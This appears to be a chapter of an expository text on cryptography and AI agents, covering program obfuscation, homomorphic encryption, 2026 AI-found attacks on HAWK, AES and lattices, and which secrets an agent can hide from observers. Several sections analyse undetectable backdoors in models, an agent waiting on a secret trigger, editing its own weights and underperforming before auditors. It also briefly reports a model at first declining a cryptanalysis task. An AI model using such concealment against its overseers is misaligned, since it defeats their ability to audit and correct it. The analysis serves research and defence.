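The strongest form of obfuscation would make reading a program no more informative than running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, call this a virtual black box, and they define it much as Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security. (The first version of their paper appeared in 2001.) For every efficient reader A, who has the obfuscated code O(C) of a program C, there must be an efficient tester S, who can only choose inputs for C and see the outputs, such that

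|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| is negligible.

An answer of 1 means "yes" to some question about the program. The tester also knows how long the program is. The reader and the tester give only yes-or-no answers, because a reader allowed longer answers could always copy out the code, which a tester may be unable to do.

This property would be valuable to anyone with a secret method. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice discovers a fast way to factor numbers. With this protection, she could sell Bob a program that breaks RSA without revealing her method. Similarly, an agent could publish its code, and a rival would learn only what he could have learned by testing the agent.

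### A program that gives itself away

Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof begins with two programs that contain the same two secret strings, α and β, each 128 bits long.

1. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
2. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

A tester who can only run C will almost certainly see only zeros. Even after a billion billion attempts, the chance of having found α is about 3 in 10^21, so the tester can't tell C from a dummy program that always outputs 0.

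A reader who has a program's code can give it to D, which outputs 1 for C and, almost certainly, 0 for the dummy. Obfuscating the code doesn't change this, because D only runs it, and an obfuscated program must give the same outputs as the original. So the reader can tell C from the dummy, which the tester can't do.

C and D can be combined into one program with a switch that selects which of the two it acts as. The reader then gives the combined program its own code as input.

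This doesn't quite work for circuits, because they accept only inputs of a fixed length and the obfuscated code may be too long. Barak and colleagues therefore replaced D with a helper program that supplies α in encrypted form and combines encrypted bits on request. The reader uses the helper to run C's code on the encrypted α, one logic gate at a time. If the encrypted result is β, the helper returns α. The encryption needs one-way functions, but so would any efficient obfuscator, so the conclusion holds whether or not one-way functions exist.

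In a stronger version of the proof, the reader can recover the entire original program, in time that grows roughly as the square of the obfuscated program's running time. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing power, or if the obfuscated program occasionally makes mistakes. Barak and colleagues also constructed a signature scheme that is secure in the usual sense, but anyone can extract its secret key from any program that produces the signatures. An agent that had such a key in its code could not let others read the code without revealing the key.

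They admit that their examples are contrived. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but particular programs may still be safe to publish. For instance, a login system can store a one-way function of a password, so a reader can see the check without learning the password. An agent could use the same technique to wait for a secret signal, and could encrypt its plan with the signal as the key. A reader would learn neither the signal nor the plan, but would see that the agent had an encrypted file and was waiting for the key.

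### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, their obfuscated versions should be impossible for any efficient reader to tell apart.

In the dispute over a resource worth 100, suppose an agent's program accepts any offer above 40. Another program calculates its limit by multiplying a 50% chance of winning by 100 and subtracting the 10 that a fight would cost. This also gives 40, so both programs accept the same offers. If the shorter program is padded with instructions that do nothing and both are obfuscated, a reader can't tell whether the agent believes its chance of winning is 50% or has some other reason for its limit.

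But the rival can still find the agent's limit, which is what he most wants to know in a negotiation, by running the program on offers of 39, 40 and 41. Obfuscation hides the agent's reasons but not its conduct. He can also simulate other situations. If the agent would attack while his army was away, he could find that out by simulating his army's absence, provided he thought to try it.

Obfuscation can hide whether an agent is waiting for an unguessable signal, which the login trick alone can't do. Suppose that one program never attacks, and another attacks only when it receives a particular 128-bit string. They don't always give the same output, so the definition doesn't directly apply. But in 2014 Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass proved that the obfuscated versions are still indistinguishable if the programs differ on only a few inputs and no efficient reader can find one.

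Barak and colleagues showed that any efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is about as good as the best alternative. Suppose some other method hides a fact about a program. Applying indistinguishability obfuscation to that method's output can't expose the fact, because readers could have applied it themselves. The original program, padded to the length of that output, does the same thing, so the obfuscated versions of the two look alike. Indistinguishability obfuscation of the padded original must therefore hide the fact too.

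### From the first candidate to older assumptions

One such obfuscator goes through all programs of the original's length in alphabetical order and outputs the first that does the same thing as the original, so equivalent programs of equal length give identical results. But for a program of 1,000 bits there are 2^1000 candidates to check.

In *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (2013), Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first efficient method for indistinguishability obfuscation. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters soon showed that this kind of obfuscation would turn any one-way function into public-key encryption. Their construction avoids the obstacle Impagliazzo and Rudich found because it obfuscates a program containing the function, rather than using the function only through its inputs and outputs. So if efficient indistinguishability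 obfuscation exists, strangers can agree on a secret whenever secure encryption with a shared key is possible.

The early obfuscation methods depended on assumptions their designers had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of these methods. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) based obfuscation on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons.

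| Assumption | Would a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|
| Diffie-Hellman secrets stay hidden on certain elliptic curves, even though a public operation called a pairing can combine points from two groups | Yes, with Shor's algorithm |
| Learning with errors is hard, so nobody can solve linear equations with a small error in every answer | No established attack |
| Nobody can solve linear equations in which most answers are exact but a few are replaced by random numbers | No established attack |
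| A generator can stretch a short seed securely even if each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed | No established attack |

In the third assumption, the share of random answers shrinks as the number of unknowns grows. With 10,000 unknowns, it might be 1%. The best known attack on these equations is subexponential. The theorem requires all four problems to resist some subexponential attacks as well as every polynomial one, which is more than most encryption requires.

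Losing one assumption is enough to invalidate the proof. The published version, by Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), uses a different assumption about curves with pairings, but Shor's algorithm would break that too. Researchers have tried to build a quantum-resistant version from lattices alone, but their attempts again rely on untested assumptions. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) broke one of these in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalysis of the Subspace Flooding Assumption for Post-Quantum iO*. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, all current lattice methods rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken, and the existence of quantum-resistant obfuscation is still an open question. If an agent published its obfuscated code today, a rival could keep a copy until someone found an attack, as with stored ciphertext.

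### The cost of obfuscation

When the 2020 result came out, Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called it "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking several days. Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has since begun building working software. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a list of its outputs would fit in a few bytes and hide its workings perfectly.

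Such a list doubles in length with every extra input bit, so it is useless for larger programs. With 64 input bits it would have about 18 billion billion entries. PSE, the research group that includes Machina iO, scheduled the first complete obfuscation of a program that size for the third quarter of 2026 on its roadmap.

Even the 50-gigabyte figure probably understates the difficulty. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025), given by a member of the team, describes the limits of the team's software in mid-2025. The software encrypted a key built into the program rather than the whole program, and it left out a step needed for full obfuscation. Its settings might also have been too optimistic to be secure.

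In *Diamond iO* (2025, revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park estimate that their theoretical improvements make one step of running an obfuscated program, previously a major bottleneck, at least 2^118 times faster. That step now accounts for less than 10^−31 per cent of the estimated total running time, so even if it took only a nanosecond, the whole calculation would take more than 30 quadrillion years. They say that obfuscation "remains far from practical". An AI model with billions of weights is also far larger than anything they have attempted.

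### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption is a more practical way to hide a calculation from whoever owns the computer. It lets the computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the result is encrypted too. Craig Gentry, then a student at Stanford, found the first such scheme in 2009.

The toy lattice scheme from earlier can do a simple calculation of this kind. Alice's secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Bob sends a nearly correct equation for a 0, and adds 8 to the right side for a 1. Suppose he sends two 1s, as 9x + y = 8 and 14x + 13y = 13. Anyone can add the two equations to get 6x + 14y = 4. Alice knows 6x + 14y is 3, so the answer is only 1 too high, and she reads a 0.

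If Bob had sent a 0 the second time, as 14x + 13y = 5, the sum would have been 6x + 14y = 13. This is 10 too high, close to half of 17, so Alice would have read a 1. Adding the equations therefore gives a 1 when the two bits differ and a 0 when they match, and whoever adds them learns neither bit. Real schemes can also multiply encrypted bits, and programmers can build any calculation from these two operations.

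The small errors grow with each operation and would eventually make the result unreadable. Gentry solved this by giving the computer an encrypted copy of the secret key, so that it could run the decryption procedure while the data stayed encrypted. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with a smaller error, but it takes a lot of computation. Calculations on encrypted data typically run a thousand to a million times slower than ordinary ones, depending on the task, scheme and hardware. At those speeds, one second of ordinary computation would take between 17 minutes and 12 days.

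An agent could use homomorphic encryption to think on a rented computer whose owner reads all its memory. But its decisions would also be encrypted, and someone would have to decrypt them before the agent could accept an offer or send an order. If the agent keeps the key on the rented computer, the owner can take it and read everything. If someone else keeps the key, the agent can't act without that person, who can also read its data. Homomorphic encryption therefore works less well for an agent with no computer of its own than for a client who sends data away and decrypts the answer on their own machine.

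Obfuscation could in principle solve this problem, because an obfuscated program could contain the key and use it only to decrypt the final result of an approved calculation. Garg and colleagues built their candidate in roughly this way, and Suegami's roadmap ends with such a program.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

An inspector can see that a program has been obfuscated, and may refuse to deal with its owner. But a neural network is hard to read even if nobody has tried to hide anything in it. That makes it a natural place for a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition.

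*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. The first is that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient inspector who can only run the model will find it. This assumes secure digital signatures, which exist if one-way functions do.

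The second result applies to certain simple training methods that compute random features of each input and learn only how to combine them. An inspector who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, still can't tell a tampered model from an honestly trained one, if a problem closely related to learning with errors is hard. This holds even if the trainer must use a prescribed method and data and can tamper only with the random numbers.

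Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive" against current ways of holding hired trainers to account. That is fair for the simple methods they study, but the second result does not cover today's language models, whose training adjusts every layer.

### Defences that don't require finding the backdoor

A user may not need to find a backdoor in advance if he can recognise the input that sets it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues treat this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer for one input, called the trigger, and the same answers almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so he can't pick an input where the function already behaved strangely.

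If the function is of a kind that can be learned from examples, the defender can learn a rule from its answers to many random inputs, which will almost certainly miss the trigger. He then compares the rule's prediction for the suspicious input with the function's answer. A mismatch suggests a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues prove that without limits on computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits, defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

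But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for programs in general, because the attacker can obfuscate the changed function. Whether an efficient defence exists therefore depends on what kind of function the network computes, and nobody knows how to tell whether a large language model computes a kind that can be defended.

Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues later showed that a user who knows something about the correct answers can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer is always the remainder after dividing a fixed multiple of the input, such as three times the input, by 101, and the model is wrong for just one of the 101 possible inputs. To get the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, say 63, and asks the model about 63 and 58, which add up to 121, or 20 after subtracting 101.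 The model answers 88 and 73, which add up to 161, or 60 after subtracting 101, and 60 is three times 20.

Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so it hits the trigger with probability 1/101, even if the attacker chose 20 because it was the trigger. The two answers therefore add up to the right result at least 98% of the time, and the user can repeat the process and take the most common result. He needs no access to the model's code. No such rule is known for tasks such as writing a letter or judging an offer.

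### Why trained networks may hide nothing this way

The theorems show that someone can deliberately hide behaviour in certain networks, not that ordinary training does so by accident. In the proofs, a trainer builds the backdoor around a secret key, but ordinary training involves no key and nobody trying to plant a backdoor. A network may be hard to read simply because researchers don't yet know how to read it. Better methods might overcome that difficulty, but no efficient method could overcome the cryptographic kind.

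*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that even a deliberate attacker can't get cryptographic protection if he works only through the labels of the training data. Suppose he labels a set of examples according to a secret rule and trains the network on them until it learns the rule. An inspector who has as many labelled examples of his own can run the same training and get a copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, both the attacker's training and the inspector's will fail.

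Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the inspector's rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a problem like learning with errors, neither the attacker nor the inspector did better than chance.

The result assumes that the inspector has representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which he may be unable to get if the trigger is rare. The attacker can also get around it by tampering with the random numbers used in training or by writing the backdoor directly into the weights. An AI agent that could edit its own weights or those of its successors might be able to do the same. The theorems on undetectable backdoors would therefore be a more serious warning about such an agent than about a network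 trained only in the ordinary way, although audits of real models have to look for both planted backdoors and hidden behaviour learned in ordinary training.

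## 2026: AI systems as codebreakers

Keystreams, public-key ciphers and obfuscated programs stop protecting their secrets if someone finds a fast enough way to solve the mathematical problems they rely on. Longer keys can compensate for faster computers, but not always for a mathematical shortcut such as the one that broke SIKE. For decades all such shortcuts came from a small community of specialists. In 2026 AI systems began to find them too, which gives some early evidence of what happens to the hardness gap when mathematical insight becomes easier to obtain.

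### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both. The more damaging attack is on HAWK, a method for signing messages, designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition.

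HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The signer picks a set of slanted arrows that can be combined to reach every point of the grid, and publishes only their lengths and the angles between them. Anyone who can work out how to combine the arrows into arrows of length 1 along the axes can forge the signer's signature.

In two dimensions, the owner might pick the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and the number 3 (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) fixes the angle between them. Adding x copies of the first arrow to y copies of the second gives an arrow with squared length 5x^2 + 6xy + 2y^2. The breaker needs whole numbers x and y that make this squared length 1, such as x = 1 and y = −1. The breaker can soon find them by trial and error here, but the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and HAWK uses hundreds or more.

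A symmetry of the grid is a way of turning or reflecting it so that every point lands on a grid point. Suppose the breaker learns that reflecting the toy grid in one of its axes replaces x with 3x + 2y and y with −4x − 3y. Arrows along that axis don't move, so for them x = 3x + 2y, which means y = −x. The breaker tries x = 1 and has the answer.

Earlier researchers had proved that an extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. The model found such a symmetry. It reveals less than the toy reflection does, because it makes the search much smaller but still leaves some searching to do. The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for all three sizes.

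| Version | Steps to find the key, before | Steps after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 8 × 10^31 times |

The smallest version of HAWK can now be broken in practice, and Anthropic has published code that does it. The larger versions are still far from breakable. The attack removes more security bits at larger sizes (26, 42 and 106), so adding a fixed number of bits would not make up for the loss. A longer key would, because the attack still takes exponential time. Even after the attack, HAWK-1024 has more security bits than HAWK-512 was supposed to have.

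Anthropic estimates that users would need keys twice as long to restore the original level of security. This was a serious drawback, since HAWK's main attraction was its small, fast signatures. Its designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, the day after the announcement, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. Nobody had to replace any software, because HAWK was still a candidate. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, because Falcon relies on a different problem.

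The attack took about 60 hours to find and check, and the computing cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly managed the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. A breaker would need four trillion times as many machines to get the same improvement against HAWK-512 from hardware alone.

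### Seven rounds of AES

The model's other target was AES-128, which has ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge a cipher's safety margin. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best earlier attacks at about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Each extra round adds little work for the user but an enormous amount for the attacker.

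The model improved an attack on seven rounds of the cipher. The attacker, who can have messages of his choice encrypted with the secret key, stores the results of one part of the calculation in a huge table, works through another part separately and looks for a match. Previously, an unknown value at one step meant he had to look up 256 versions of each result. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 versions, so one lookup per result is now enough.

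Suppose someone has added the same unknown number to every entry in the list 5, 9, 20. The gaps between the entries are 4 and 11 whatever the number was, so a breaker can find the original list in a table by looking up the gaps instead of subtracting every possible number in turn. The model's fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, uses a more complicated calculation that takes extra time, but with some further savings the whole attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than before, depending on the measure.

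That amounts to eight to ten bits of security. It has no practical effect, because the attack needs 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years to encrypt at a billion a second. The attack also covers three fewer rounds than the real cipher uses.

The model at first declined to look for an attack, replying that AES was the most studied cipher of its kind and that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to keep looking for something new. It produced the main idea three days later and refined it over the next few days, writing about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

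Anthropic also reports early results on other shared-key ciphers. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, takes 2^86 steps. The model's attack on the same 13 rounds recovers the key within hours on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. None of these attacks breaks the full cipher, because the designers used many more rounds than anyone could attack at the time.

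### How often the models succeed

Anthropic chose which results to announce, so those results don't show how often such attempts succeed. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks, gives a better idea of that. Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, took most of the schemes from NIST's past competitions. A model gets the source code of a scheme and has to write a program that breaks it, for instance by recovering a key held by another program. The researchers then test the attack by running it again with new random keys, so nobody has to check a proof.

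They tested three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download.

| Schemes | Number | How many each model broke |
|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 49 | 32 to 42 |
| No known practical attack, at full strength | 142 | 6 to 12 |
| Weakened versions of these, such as smaller keys or fewer rounds | Several for most schemes | 24 to 61 |

A model could do well on the first group by remembering published attacks, but when the researchers read the models' working, they found that many successful attacks used a different method from the published one. The problem with the other groups is that some attacks exploited gaps in a scheme's specification, and others exploited mistakes introduced when a language model helped to weaken the schemes.

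At least one successful attack revealed a flaw in the design itself. SpoC, a shared-key scheme, had no known practical attack until two of the Claude models independently found a way to recover its whole 128-bit key, using the same two requests to the program that held it. Another attack exposed an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a public-key scheme.

Most of these schemes lost their competitions, and some received little attention before or afterwards, so we learn less from a break of one than we would from a break of AES. The models also fell far short of solving all the weakened versions. The results suggest that the most immediate danger is to ciphers that few experts have studied closely, some of which may be in use. An attacker doesn't need a laboratory's best model to look for flaws in them, since even GLM-5.2 broke 32 of the 49 schemes in the first group.

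### A faster algorithm that nobody can use

In October 2026 AI systems produced a different kind of result, about how fast the time needed to solve a whole class of problems must grow. Since 1999 many computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi. It holds that the worst-case time needed to solve satisfiability problems with at most three variables in each condition grows exponentially with the total number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm whose worst-case time grows slightly more slowly than that.

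OpenAI had checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third expert, Ryan Williams, would examine the proof, though they warned that their involvement did not certify it as correct. By November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) were treating the hypothesis as false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

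*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates when a method of this kind would become useful. With n variables, its running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where O hides a constant factor. The saving comes from dividing by √(log n), which grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 4.5 for a million variables and only about 10 for 2^100 variables. The paper estimates that no algorithm of the type it studies would beat existing methods on problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down.

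The number of steps also still grows nearly exponentially. Brunner and colleagues think it plausible that no algorithm solves these problems in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The October results therefore overturned an assumption behind hundreds of papers but did not make any cipher in use easier to break.

### Structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers about the lattice problems behind most post-quantum encryption. An unreleased version of Claude had found the results. Rumours had circulated for two weeks before the release, including false claims that someone had broken RSA.

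One of the papers exploits a shortcut that designers take to make lattice schemes smaller and faster. In the earlier toy example of learning with errors, Alice had two secret numbers, x and y, and chose new multipliers for every equation. A structured scheme makes several equations from each set of multipliers. From 4 and 7, for instance, Alice could make two equations, one starting with 4x − 7y and the other with 7x + 4y. With blocks of 256 unknowns, a structured scheme needs only 256 multipliers to make 256 equations, while an unstructured scheme needs 65,536.

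The structured version is called Ring-LWE when it has a single block of unknowns and Module-LWE when it has several. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes Module-LWE as lying between Ring-LWE and the unstructured problem. NIST's ML-KEM and its counterpart for signatures, ML-DSA, are based on module lattices. The repetition follows an exact public rule, so a codebreaker can try to exploit it too.

Anthropic's paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves certain versions of these structured problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows like n^(log n) or, more generally, like 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. This growth is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential, and even slower than 2^√n once n is large. No previously published general attack on these problems was nearly as fast asymptotically.

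At the key sizes in use, however, the new attack is far slower than the old ones. As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log n)^4), with logarithms to base 2.

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^4,096 |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^262,144 | 2^160,000 |

The new attack is faster than the old one only when n exceeds about 500,000. Above that, lengthening the key adds less security than it did before. For example, doubling n from 1,048,576 adds 262,144 bits of security against the old attack but only about 34,000 against the new one.

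The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, studied the papers before their release. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST intends the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so the older attacks are faster by a factor of 2 to the power of several hundred.

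According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the new attack gains its advantage as the blocks get longer. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of length 256 and get more security by adding blocks. The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on moving from a smaller version of ML-KEM to a larger one.

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) reached the same conclusion, saying that the attack would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice expert at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". He belongs to CIRG, so his view is not independent of the panel's.

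### What the lattice papers change

Even if quantum computers were plentiful, the attack would still take far more work than hiding for large enough n, because quasi-polynomial growth eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The structured problems could therefore still provide one-way functions. Shor's algorithm is a much more serious attack in this respect because it runs in polynomial time.

The new algorithm does weaken a reason for trusting structured lattices. Daniel J. Bernstein had long warned that their extra structure might help attackers, and the algorithm shows that it can, at least asymptotically. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result "a limited signal" that people might find other weaknesses in future. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and says the main question is whether they will make the standards easier to break.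 IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and are based on OpenAI's algorithm for satisfiability.

The other three papers mostly support lattice encryption. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing methods work. Such links can help the hider, because they let designers base a cipher on a problem that has resisted everyone's attempts to solve it, as Shannon recommended.

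Anthropic also said that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes will resist quantum computers. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the model searched, since a hundred serious failed attacks on a cipher are better evidence of its security than one. Chris Peikert, a member of the panel, has asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

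*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (July 2026) presents a method that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found in conversation with the paper's author. The method solves a problem closely related to learning with errors. It does not currently threaten unstructured lattices, because it needs a quasi-polynomial number of specially prepared quantum states and the known way of making them from learning with errors supplies only a polynomial number. Someone who found a way to supply more states, or to manage with fewer, could turn the method into an attack on ordinary lattice encryption.

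CIRG advises continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer far smaller than the new attack needs would break RSA and elliptic curves. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids that combine different kinds of problem. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually together with an older method.

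Signatures don't need lattices, since one-way functions are enough to make them. Key agreement and computing on encrypted data need more structure. Buterin said in response to the papers that researchers "desperately need" alternatives for systems that compute on encrypted data, at least as a backup. Moving to unstructured lattices would help in some cases, but it would make the systems less efficient, as longer keys would have made HAWK.

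### Who gains from cheap insight

The results of 2026 make it easy to argue that intelligence favours the breaker. A shortcut can help a codebreaker more than any number of extra machines, and a model found one for attacking HAWK for less than a small team of cryptographers would cost for a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a November paper in which AI helped make the quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. A government or criminal group that found a comparable shortcut would have good reason to keep it secret.

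Designers can use the same tools before attackers do. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June, before anyone depended on the scheme. If the designers had had the model in 2022, they could have looked for the symmetry before entering the competition. Vaikuntanathan argues that only attacks by the best available AI models would make people trust cryptography more. A cipher that survives such attacks has passed a harder test than most ciphers in use today have faced.

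This helps the hider only with messages he has not yet sent. A breaker who stores records encrypted in 2026 can attack them with the models of 2046. Nobody knows how many bits of security those models will remove, but the HAWK attack suggests that a wide margin is worthwhile. A hider who had chosen HAWK-1024 when HAWK-512 seemed enough would still be safe from the known attacks.

A more intelligent attacker can also find only the shortcuts that exist. If the best possible attack on a cipher takes exponential time, even the most capable attacker imaginable needs that long, and a longer key keeps him out. The AI results so far are fairly consistent with this. The attack on HAWK takes exponential time, the attack on structured lattices takes less than exponential but more than polynomial time, and the gains against AES amount to a few bits on a reduced version. SpoC is the exception, and its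 designers could have avoided the flaw if anyone had noticed it. But AI systems have been doing serious cryptanalysis for only about a year, which is too short to conclude that the remaining problems have no shortcuts.

For now, the new attacks are harder for people to check than for AI systems to produce. Practical attacks pose the greatest threat but are the easiest to check, because anyone can run one and see whether it recovers the key. Theoretical attacks, such as the one on structured lattices, are the hardest to check because no existing machine could run them. Anthropic published Lean proofs for its lattice papers, and Lean can confirm that each proof establishes its formal statement. But Anthropic says that only AI models have compared those statements with what the papers claim, and Martin reported in December that no independent mathematician had yet checked the proofs.

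## Which of an AI agent's secrets the gap protects

If AES and at least one public-key scheme survive everything AI codebreakers try, an agent that encrypts its secrets with a long enough key will be safe from anyone who has only the ciphertext. Most observers have more than that, since they may be able to watch what the agent does, test it or break into its computer. The hardness gap therefore protects a secret only if nothing else the agent shows reveals it and the ciphertext is the observer's only route to it.

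An AI agent might want to hide its messages, stored plans, weights, aims, capabilities or conduct. Messages can come close to meeting both conditions, while conduct usually meets neither.

| Secret | Does a key protect it? | What leaks anyway | What happens as both sides grow more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Yes, their content | Who is talking, when and how much | Observers learn more from size and timing, but the hider can remove this leak at a fixed cost |
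| Stored plans | Yes, until the agent uses them | Preparations, and the readable copy in memory | Depends on who finds flaws in the agent's software first |
| Weights | Yes in storage, but usually not while the model runs | Outputs that a rival can train on | Rivals can probably copy more of the model's abilities from the same outputs |
| Aims | No, only a written statement of them | Every choice that serves them | Observers infer more from each choice, and disguise costs the hider more |
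| Capabilities | No, only a description of them | Every task the agent does in view of others | Unclear, because agents may get better at underperforming as fast as auditors get better at testing |
| Conduct | No, although a key can make some choices unpredictable | The act itself | Observers see and record more of it |

An agent can encrypt its messages, plans and weights because they are data. An aim or a capability is a fact about how the agent behaves, and encrypting a file that describes it doesn't change the behaviour. A chess program can encrypt its rating with a 256-bit key, but anyone who plays it a few dozen times will have a fair idea of the rating.

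### What seven concessions reveal

An agent is negotiating over the resource worth 100. It will accept no less than it expects to get from a fight, which is 40 if its chance of winning is 50% and 60 if its chance is 70%. It stores this limit encrypted with a 256-bit key. Its rival at first thinks the two limits are equally likely.

In each round the agent either lowers its demand a little or refuses to move. An agent with a limit of 40 concedes in 60% of rounds, and one with a limit of 60 concedes in 30%. A concession is twice as likely if the limit is 40, so by Bayes' rule each one doubles the rival's odds that the limit is 40.

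| Concessions | Odds that the limit is 40 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |

After seven concessions in a row, the rival is almost certain of the limit, even though he has not tried any of the 2^256 keys and the cipher is as strong as it was at the start.

Semantic security allows this because it guarantees only that the ciphertext adds nothing to what an efficient observer could work out without it. Suppose two rivals watch the seven concessions, and only one has a copy of the encrypted limit. Both arrive at odds of 128 to 1. The copy gave its owner no advantage, so the encryption met its guarantee.

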